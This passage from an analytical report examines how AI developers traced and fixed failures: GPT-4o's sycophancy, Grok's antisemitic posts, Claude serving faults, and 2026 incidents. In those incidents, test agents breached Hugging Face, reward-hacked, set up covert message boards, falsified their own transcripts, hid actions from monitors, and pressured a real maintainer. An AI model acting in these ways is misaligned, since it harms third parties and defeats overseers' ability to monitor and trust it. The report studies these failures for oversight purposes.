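These numbers reflect a benefit to the people whose posts stayed up, but they do not establish that Meta's classifiers improved. Switching off a classifier ends its wrongful removals along with its correct ones. Raising the threshold also improves precision, as in the example of the 1,200 nude posts, without changing the model. Meta attributed the progress up to the autumn of 2025 to "more targeted deployment of automated systems", which is a change in where the software runs rather than in the model.

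Cutting back automated moderation can still be the right response. If a classifier for mild insults is wrong half the time and nobody can improve it soon, switching it off may do less harm than leaving it on. The people targeted by the insults then have to find and report them. In April 2025 the Board made 17 recommendations related to the overhaul, including better enforcement of the rules on bullying and harassment. It also asked Meta to examine how the changes might affect LGBT people and users outside the West, and to report every six months. In June, Meta answered that it was assessing the feasibility of doing so.

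Meta would have to publish both how much forbidden content its software misses and how much content it wrongly removes to show whether a model has been repaired or is just removing less. The closest measure it publishes is prevalence, the estimated share of all views that go to content that breaks a rule. Meta reported that prevalence stayed consistent in most areas after the cut. In the third quarter of 2025, it rose for nudity and violent content on Facebook and Instagram, and for bullying on Facebook. Meta attributed these increases largely to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work, which affected how they labelled the samples used to estimate prevalence. If that explanation is right, the increases may not be real, but comparisons with earlier quarters are also less reliable.

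There is one sign that the models themselves have improved. Meta has begun to replace its older systems with large language models, and it credits them with reducing the prevalence of nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% of views at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Overall precision on Facebook stayed at about the same level as in the previous autumn. This suggests better models rather than a higher threshold, which would have let more nudity through.

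However, the precision figure covers all of Meta's rules together, so wrongful removals for nudity could have increased without noticeably changing it. Meta had also said in March that it would start using AI to measure prevalence, so the new method could account for part of the fall. Meta's reports on the change don't include precision for nudity alone or a test of the new models on medical images like the one from Brazil, either of which would help settle the matter.

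## Post-mortems of GPT-4o, Grok and Claude

OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic train their own language models and run the chatbots built on them, so they receive users' complaints directly, as Meta does. In 2025 each had a conspicuous failure and published a post-mortem explaining what went wrong and what it corrected. OpenAI traced its failure to training, xAI to instructions in the code around the model, and Anthropic to the servers that ran it.

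| | OpenAI's GPT-4o | xAI's Grok | Anthropic's Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | Flattered users and encouraged bad ideas | Posted antisemitic messages | Gave worse or garbled answers |
| Cause, according to the company | A new mix of training rewards | Outdated instructions brought back by a code update | Three faults in the serving system |
| Duration | About five days in April 2025 | 16 hours in July 2025 | About six weeks from 5 August 2025 |
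| Main correction | Return to the previous version | Removal of the instructions | Repairs to routing, settings and code |

### Flattery in GPT-4o

GPT-4o was the main model behind ChatGPT in the spring of 2025, when 500 million people used the chatbot each week. On Thursday 24 April, OpenAI began releasing an update that made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried to please people at the expense of honest advice. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had convinced the company that something was wrong. Staff changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

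OpenAI updates models like GPT-4o in two stages. It first trains the model to imitate good answers written by people or other models. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One signal may score correctness and another safety. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in ChatGPT.

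Adding a new reward signal can weaken the influence of the existing ones, even if nobody changes them. Suppose a user plans to put all their savings into a friend's café. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on expected user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings make up 10% of the total reward, the candid answer scores higher overall, 0.76 to 0.63. At 40%, the flattering answer does, 0.72 to 0.64.

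OpenAI believes that something similar happened. In its early assessment, the changes in the update together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The changes involved the ratings, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. The post-mortem doesn't include a test of the model retrained without the ratings, which would have shown how much they contributed.

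### Why the update passed its tests

Results generally looked good on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with other users', people seemed to like the update. But the test partly measured thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to earn, so it could not show that the ratings were a poor goal.

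Safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the release process did not yet use their work.

Some of the expert testers who try each model by hand reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI released the update anyway because users in the trial had reacted positively, and later called this "the wrong call". The decision was harder at the time than it looks now, because testers who dislike a new tone may just be used to the old one, and a vague feeling is hard to weigh against good trial results. A specific test for sycophancy would have given the testers a measurement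 to compare with those results.

### Which promises OpenAI kept

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It made more specific commitments in a fuller post-mortem a few days later. Readers can check some of them against the system cards that OpenAI publishes with its models to describe their safety tests.

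| Promise | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before release | OpenAI did so for GPT-5 in August 2025 |
| Change training to reduce flattery | OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a sycophancy score as a reward |
| Test for other problems in behaviour | Later cards include tests on emotional reliance and mental health |
| Tell users about small updates | OpenAI announced a subtle change to GPT-5's tone |
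| Let behaviour problems block a release | OpenAI now has alignment tests that can block wide internal use of a model, but it introduced them after a different incident |
| Give testers' impressions more weight, and add an optional early trial | Hard to judge from system cards, which mainly report test results |

The best evidence that the training change worked comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of messages resembling real conversations, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 (lower is better). In an early trial, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. The card's section on sycophancy does not specify a score that would have stopped the release.

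OpenAI also extended the work to people in distress. In October 2025, it updated ChatGPT's default model with help from more than 170 mental health experts, and reported that the update reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) still includes tests on emotional reliance.

### Grok's outdated instructions

xAI is Elon Musk's AI company, and its chatbot Grok replies publicly to posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Four days later the company apologised and blamed an update to code that runs before the chatbot. The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic, racist posts* quotes the company's claim that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". The update had brought back outdated instructions, which made Grok susceptible to extremist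 views in the posts it was answering. xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and promised further tests.

Maginative lists the instructions that xAI blamed. They told Grok that it was not afraid to offend politically correct people, that it should reply like a human and be engaging, and that its reply should reflect the tone and language of the post, which meant being hateful in a hateful thread.

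If xAI is right, deleting the instructions was the correct way to end the incident, but the model may still have a weakness. None of the listed instructions was to praise Hitler, and better training might have kept Grok from doing so whatever the tone set in the prompt. The same weakness could reappear in another product whose prompt includes an instruction to match users' style. xAI could check by giving the same posts and instructions to several models. If only Grok produced antisemitic replies, its training would be a contributing factor.

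Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University, thought a change in training was more likely than a system prompt to explain Grok's behaviour. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, he compared relying on one prompt to prevent Nazi rhetoric to attaching an aeroplane's wings with duct tape. Messing was speaking before xAI had described the outdated instructions, and about a different line in Grok's public prompt, which told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. His doubts don't refute xAI's account, but his point about weak training still applies.

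Futurism cites a report in The Information in which someone who had worked closely with Grok's models said the new version seemed to lack basic controls that developers usually add after the first stage of training. Musk's comments also cast doubt on the claim that the model had nothing to do with the incident. On the day of the apology, he wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix Grok's political extremes with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He expected the next foundation model to be much better. He was commenting on Grok's political balance in general, not reporting a finding about the 16 hours, but the remark suggests he thought the training needed to change as well.

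xAI had already blamed a prompt once that year. In May, Grok repeatedly brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, and Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that the company attributed this to an unauthorised modification and then published the prompt. Publication lets outsiders inspect the official instructions, but it could not prevent other code from adding old ones in July. Outsiders have much less to go on when they try to judge the model itself. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* points out that xAI discloses little about its training data or methods.

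### Three faults in Claude's servers

In early August 2025, users began complaining that Claude's answers had got worse. The complaints looked much like the usual variation in feedback, and Anthropic did not investigate until late August. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that engineers found three separate faults, none of them in the model's weights.

The earliest problem began on 5 August, when the system started misrouting 0.8% of requests for Sonnet 4, a Claude model, to servers set up for very long texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work among its servers increased the misrouting, which reached 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had a bad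 experience throughout while others noticed nothing.

A wrong setting introduced on 25 August sometimes inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or put obvious errors into computer code. The remaining fault involved the step in which the software picks the next word from the most probable candidates. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the software occasionally dropped the most probable candidate, and they added a workaround. They removed the workaround in August, believing they had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable candidates. After its removal, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

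Anthropic's evaluations did not pick up the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and partly because the scores were noisy. As a rough illustration, suppose engineers had put 1,000 test questions through the live system in early August. About eight would have reached the wrong servers, and even if Claude had got all eight wrong as a result, its score would have fallen by only 0.8 percentage points. If a model normally gets 80% right, chance alone typically moves its score by more than a point on a test this size.

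Privacy rules also slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic limits engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so engineers could not simply open the bad conversations and look for a pattern. Unlike the makers of medical scribes that delete their recordings, Anthropic could partly get around this because users could send it examples, and it asked them to keep doing so.

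Anthropic corrected the routing, reversed the wrong setting and replaced the faulty shortcut with an exact calculation. It added a check for unexpected characters before each release and developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones. It also promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users, and to build tools for investigating complaints without reducing privacy. When it published the post-mortem on 17 September, the routing fix was still being rolled out to Amazon's cloud service, which also sells access to Claude.

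### A second round of complaints about Claude

Seven months later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* described a similar episode. Users had complained for weeks that Claude was getting worse, and Anthropic again could not reproduce the problem in its evaluations at first. This time the faults were in the products built around the model.

On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort to shorten long waits. Its tests showed a slight loss of quality, which it judged acceptable, but users disagreed and it reversed the change on 7 April. A separate update was meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. Because of a bug, the software deleted it on every later turn, so Claude lost track of why it was doing things. On 16 April, Anthropic added a prompt instruction limiting text between actions to 25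 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had found no harm, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

The September remedies mainly addressed server faults, and these changes reached users by another route. Staff had also been using versions of Claude Code that differed from the public one, and two unrelated internal experiments hid the deletion bug from them. Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact public version. It also committed to running broad evaluations for each model on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to testing the effect of each line by removing it.

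An ill-considered prompt, a lost record of earlier reasoning and worse weights can all make Claude seem less intelligent to users, so their complaints may not reveal the cause. Retraining would have been the wrong fix in both of Anthropic's episodes.

### From a complaint to a new version

The post-mortems and system cards each describe parts of how developers get from a complaint to a corrected model. One such complaint might be that a model sometimes drops the word "not" when it shortens a text.

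1. Some users click thumbs-down. Their ratings show that they disliked the answer, but not why.
2. A few users send a report or support ticket with the original and the shortened text, which lets engineers see exactly what happened.
3. Analysts estimate how common the fault is. Software removes identifying details from a sample of conversations, and another model checks each shortened text for a missing "not".
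4. Engineers decide how urgent the problem is and which part of the system is to blame. They rerun the text without the system prompt, on different servers and with the previous model. If only the new model makes the mistake under every condition, training is the likely cause.
5. Someone writes a regression test that includes the reported text and many new ones in which a missing "not" reverses the meaning.
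6. Developers change the training data or rewards. In the meantime they may add a line to the system prompt, which is quicker but, as OpenAI noted in the GPT-5 card, has a more limited effect.
7. The next version has to pass the new test and the old ones, and then goes to a small group of users. After the full release, analysts repeat their count on real conversations.

A company can sometimes correct a fault before finding its cause. OpenAI was able to withdraw the GPT-4o update first and work out what went wrong afterwards, because the fault had arrived with one identifiable release. The faults in Claude overlapped and affected different users at different times, so Anthropic's engineers did not know which change to undo.

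### Tests made from real conversations

OpenAI now turns some complaints directly into tests. The GPT-6 Astra card describes a test built from de-identified chats in which users had flagged a factual error. It measures whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the one the user reported. Astra was significantly less likely to repeat the reported errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Like Nabla's test on the 187 Whisper clips, this comparison favours the new model, because it uses questions that older models got wrong.

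A random sample of conversations avoids that bias. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method OpenAI has begun to use. Researchers take recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model then writes the next answer. A grading model checks these answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool, and the researchers use the share of bad answers to forecast how often the new model will misbehave. After release, they grade real traffic in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

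OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Among the kinds of misbehaviour whose real frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, its simulation of deployment correctly predicted a rise or fall 84% of the time. OpenAI's older test, built from prompts that had previously caused trouble, covers only forbidden content, such as sexual material. On the kinds of misbehaviour that both methods covered, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the older test 54%. The simulation's typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

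The simulation did less well against the simplest forecast, which is that nothing will change. For GPT-5.4, it was more accurate than that forecast on only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and it was not more accurate on average. Many rates had barely moved since the previous model, which favours the simple forecast. The simulation was more accurate in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the cases where a developer most needs a warning.

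The largest error involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browsing tool to do a sum and presents it as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers may be able to reduce. In an analysis run after GPT-5.1's release, they found that the method would have revealed the model's calculator hacking beforehand.

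Models may behave better if they recognise that they are being tested, which is another reason to test them with realistic conversations. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, but it classified almost all of the tasks in some conventional coding tests as tests.

The method can't measure misbehaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, so developers still need tests that deliberately provoke rare and dangerous failures. Apart from a study of OpenAI's own staff, Williams and colleagues used only ChatGPT conversations whose users had allowed their data to be used. They left out business accounts and everything sent through OpenAI's programming interface, which other companies' products usually use to connect to its models. The sample would therefore miss a fault that appears only in, for example, a start-up's tool for law firms.

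Outside researchers can try the method with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. OpenAI found that forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on its own recent data. The WildChat forecasts are accurate enough to be useful to an auditor without access to private chats.

### Training on the test

A test built from a failure contains the kind of examples developers want for training, but also using it for training can make its results meaningless. Suppose a grading model detects sycophancy mainly from compliments. If developers reward low sycophancy scores, the model being trained may learn to stop writing "What a brilliant idea!" while still agreeing with users who are wrong. The score would improve, and people reading it couldn't tell that the model was still sycophantic.

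OpenAI took some of this risk with GPT-5. It used a sycophancy score as a reward in training and then reported sycophancy scores as evidence of improvement. The system card does not specify whether training and testing used the same grading method. Measured sycophancy also fell sharply in the user trial, which shows that the improvement carried over to new conversations. But if the same kind of grader assessed those conversations, it could have missed the same subtler forms of flattery.

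OpenAI was more careful with a test it built after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026. The test places a tempting target outside the assigned task and records whether the model attacks it. OpenAI penalised cheating in other training tasks but created no exercises aimed at this test. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the target in 55.4% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. This is better evidence that the training carried over to an unfamiliar situation, although OpenAI warns that the test covers only one narrow kind of temptation.

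Even if developers keep a test out of training, they gradually select for it if they compare twenty candidate versions and always release the one with the best score. They need to write new cases from time to time, and ideally have people check some of the answers.

### Feedback that causes the next fault

OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings to make GPT-4o more helpful, but they probably contributed to its sycophancy. After the flattery was removed, users found GPT-5 too formal, so OpenAI made it friendlier. A post on the company's forum, *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, quotes its assurance that internal tests found no rise in sycophancy. OpenAI was therefore using the new test for a small change of tone, the kind of update that had gone wrong in April.

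Publicity about a failure can also end up in a chatbot's answers. A few days after the Hitler posts, xAI explained that when users asked its new model, Grok 4, for its surname, the model had searched the web, found the "MechaHitler" meme and given that as the answer. Willison (2025) quotes the explanation and links to the prompt changes xAI made in response.

In the most detailed example, which was harmless, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this to "Nerdy", an optional personality for the chatbot. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of the word, nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest. A reward meant to encourage playful language had been giving higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

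OpenAI applied that reward only when the Nerdy personality was switched on, yet the habit spread to ordinary answers. The company then trained further on some of the model's answers, including ones that mentioned goblins, which made the next model more likely to mention them. With a more serious fault, such as agreeing with a user's delusions, the same loop could do harm before anyone noticed a trend.

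OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creatures out of its training data. But training of GPT-5.5 had started before anyone found the cause, and that model also had the habit. OpenAI had to add an instruction about goblins to the prompt of Codex, its programming assistant. The investigation also gave its researchers new tools for auditing a model's behaviour. One comparison that exposed the goblins would also work for more serious habits. Researchers compare the rewards for two answers to the same question, one with the suspect feature and one without.

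## Investigations of OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents in 2026

OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic wrote the 2025 post-mortems about their own systems, and outsiders could check little of what they wrote. After two incidents in July 2026, outside researchers read the logs of OpenAI's agents and reran an Anthropic model. In both incidents, testers were measuring how well AI agents could hack, with some safeguards switched off. The targets were supposed to be simulated, but some agents went outside the test and acted against real organisations and people.

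### Who noticed the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was running the first test, ExploitGym, itself. The test gives an agent a program with a known weakness and asks it to use that weakness to obtain a hidden code. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone and without the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, hundreds of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, and copied private data and login credentials. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

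Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, shut the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the incident on 16 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face knew an AI agent system was responsible, but not which model. On 17 July OpenAI, as an ordinary customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On 19 July OpenAI's security monitoring picked up unusual activity in its own research systems, and staff traced it to ExploitGym. They found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had left behind. When they warned Hugging Face on 20 July, it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in. OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident on 21 July.

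OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes earlier chances to stop the agents. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents leaving each other messages on a shared internal service and reaching the internet without permission. Also in May, agents in an unrelated run used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to ExploitGym and the message board but advised that the test could continue. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the shared service, and investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of it.

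Engineers closed the routes they knew about and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had a new board and internet access. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had believed the problem was fixed. The leaders in charge of the response had not known about the message board or understood what it meant. They repaired a security fault, but the agents' conduct was also a fault in the model. One team's finding from May had not reached the people who needed it in July.

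### What OpenAI named as the causes

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names four patterns that contributed to the incident: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that looked impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents taking on goals from one another. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

OpenAI searched the training records for the source of these habits. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post on a mock social network and set its "updated" time to a particular value. The website offered no way to do this, so the agent took control of the machine it was running on, changed the time and received a reward. In another, an agent had to rebuild a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to copy the original and received a reward for that too. Automated reviews showed that this sort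 of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about level during training, but serious cases, such as agents passing each other data, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks the behaviour spread from exercises in which agents are supposed to cooperate through an official tool. The research model had also been training during the weeks when the improvised message board and the internet were accessible.

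The test itself contributed to agents' use of the message board. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those 198 are probably impossible. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI allowed them to work longer.

The evidence about the test conditions is stronger than the evidence about training, because OpenAI could change the conditions and repeat the tests. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI added the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. OpenAI also shows that bad habits grew during training while it was rewarding them, and writes that this "may have contributed". It could test this further by training a second copy of the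 model without the faulty exercises and comparing the two, but the technical report doesn't include such an experiment.

### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI made its most drastic correction early, on 25 July, when it stopped training and running the research model and the models derived from it, and locked away the weights. These steps did not change the process that had produced the model. The August plan addresses that process.

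| Area | Promised changes |
|---|---|
| Training | More examples about unauthorised access and harm to third parties; penalties for misconduct in more exercises; practice at resisting messages from unverified sources; thresholds for intervening in a training run |
| Evaluation and monitoring | Tests of conduct for internal models as well as released ones; audits for kinds of misconduct that existing tests miss; automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions |
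| Security | Stronger isolation, tighter limits on internet access, tools for stopping a test quickly |
| Incident response | Rules on which conduct staff must escalate and who can stop a test |

Under a new rule that would have applied to the alert of 27 June, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they receive one of the most serious warnings and cannot confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitoring with this incident in mind, so the monitoring should do well on this case.

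OpenAI's list of training changes does not include removing impossible tasks, although the company blames them for much of what happened. It says it tries to fix broken tasks but cannot easily guarantee, at the scale of its training, that every task is solvable. It does promise to train models to be more honest about failure, which might make an agent more likely to report that a task can't be done.

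### METR's six days at OpenAI

METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

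The investigators studied the agents' motives as recorded in their written reasoning. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the hidden codes without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they assumed in their reasoning that a scorer would read the record of their actions and reject any code obtained by cheating. Hundreds of agents then worked on ways to fool this scorer, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of a search for information about the scorer.

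OpenAI's version of the test had no such scorer. An agent that simply submitted the code would have passed, so the attack gained the agents nothing.

Wijk and colleagues had software label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. The scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and the two motives overlap.

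The right correction still depends on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI's technical report mostly describes agents looking for answers online, though OpenAI's shorter account also discusses the scorer. If the agents were mainly trying to get answers, keeping answers out of reach would remove much of the reason for the conduct. If they were mainly trying to deceive a grader, the same conduct could appear in any task with an automated grader, and a developer would have to address it in training.

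The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside the task, but this rarely stopped them. One agent refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to get access). The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one. The agents often tried to conceal their actions, nearly always from automated checks.

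### How the evidence grew

The first visit lasted only two days. OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts, which are records of an agent's reasoning and actions, and later added about 200 more. It had found them by searching for signs of the intrusion. On a second visit, the investigators found that these transcripts covered only a minority of the agents' activity, and OpenAI checked and put the share at about 30%. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, found by searching for any use of the main message board. The final collection of about 1,300 transcripts covered just over 90% of the activity on the board.

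The larger collection changed the findings. The investigators didn't learn until the third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. They found tampering in at least 96 transcripts, always as small, obvious tests. They couldn't rule out subtler cases, since successful tampering might leave no trace. If they had stopped after two days, they would have treated the logs as more reliable than they were.

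Wijk and colleagues also had far too much material to read themselves in the time available, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, although agents running on the same model had joined the attack. They found that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with an innocent description. Their counts of the agents' motives are therefore less certain than their timeline of events.

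The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse, and whether OpenAI's corrections would work. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators state that a note marks every removal important to their conclusions. One such note covers details about how the research model was trained and used. Readers therefore have an independent account of what the agents did, but only OpenAI's account of why training produced agents that would do it.

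### The UK test

On 28 July, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a hacking test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 instances, in 122 attempts at two challenges, of sustained action by AI agents against real people and organisations. In the most serious instance, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The attempt failed, and AISI knows of no harm to anyone.

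The institute accepted part of the blame. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, and it had set up the tasks incorrectly, so they had no apparent solution. It also had not told the models to avoid manipulating people. In a statement quoted by Cyber Daily, it said it had not been clear that such instructions were necessary for models "with alignment training", which is meant to make them respect such limits. Impossible tasks therefore contributed to both July incidents, which occurred in tests run by different organisations on models from different developers.

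According to AISI's technical paper, quoted by Willison, AISI could not at first tell how far Mythos 5 had recognised that it was dealing with real people. If the model had mistaken them for part of the simulation, the natural correction would be to give it clearer information about what was real, but that would not solve the problem if it would have attacked anyway.

### The replays

AISI rebuilt the situation as a simulation and reran it, changing what the model was told about its target and trying other models. The researchers also separately asked each model whether the action was within the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often wrote that the people were simulated and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. The model also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm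 real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems, though less prominently.

AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that, in one variation of the replays, telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. A mistaken belief about the target therefore doesn't seem to have been the main cause, because correcting it should have made some difference. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the replays were simulations and the model may have had good reason to doubt what the researchers told it. Its answer to a separate question also may not reflect what influenced it during the task.

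Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad conduct as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. This seems right, because a developer that dismissed every such case would have no reason to retrain the model, and the same excuse could appear in its reasoning when the target was real.

Anthropic examined the original transcripts and published its assessment on the same day. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic judged its own model more harshly than a company might be expected to, and faulted the model as well as the test. To change its training in response, Anthropic would have to trace the conduct to particular exercises or rewards, as OpenAI tried to do. An outside tester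 can rerun a model many times but cannot trace its conduct in this way without the developer's training records.

### Better conduct or better recognition of tests

Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's replays, but they also wrote more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the drop in attacks.

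To see whether a drop in attacks comes from better training or from recognising the test, a tester might compare the new model's attack rate in replays where it mentions a test with its rate in the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old model attacks in 40 of 100 replays and a new one in 10 of 100, and that the new model mentions a test in 80 of its replays. If eight of its 10 attacks occur in the 20 replays where it doesn't mention a test, its attack rate there is still 40%, and recognising the test could account for the whole improvement. If only two occur there, the rate is 10% whether or not it mentions a test, and better training is the more likely explanation.

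Even then, a model could respond to signs of a test without writing about them. Models also do not always react the same way when they recognize a test. Mythos 5 often wrote that its targets were simulated and attacked them, whereas the newer models more often mentioned a test and held back. Tests as realistic as OpenAI's simulated conversations would help, provided they cannot reach real people.

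OpenAI's evidence of improvement needs the same check. GPT-6 Astra attacked nothing in the test that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face breach, but that result is much weaker evidence if Astra recognised that it was being tested. Even if training improved the newer models from either company, the July incidents may not be the reason, since developers also change training between versions for other purposes.

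### An incident found seven months later

The Hugging Face breach prompted other searches. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

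The first scan missed the fourth incident because it overlooked a set of transcripts. Anthropic found them in August while assembling a complete set of records for METR, which had agreed to investigate but had not properly started. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. As with METR's use of GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depends on how well a model judges transcripts from models in its own family.

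| Incident | Event | Testers or developer noticed | Public account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 21 July |
| UK test | 25–28 July | 28 July | 4 August |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | 9 September |

In each case, whoever was running the test or had trained the model published in much less time than the seven months Anthropic took to notice its January incident. A disclosure deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would not have shortened that delay. If Anthropic had routinely searched its logs, the affected organisations could have changed passwords and looked for damage much sooner, whether or not any law required notice. Anthropic says it has now notified all of them.

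### What investigators need

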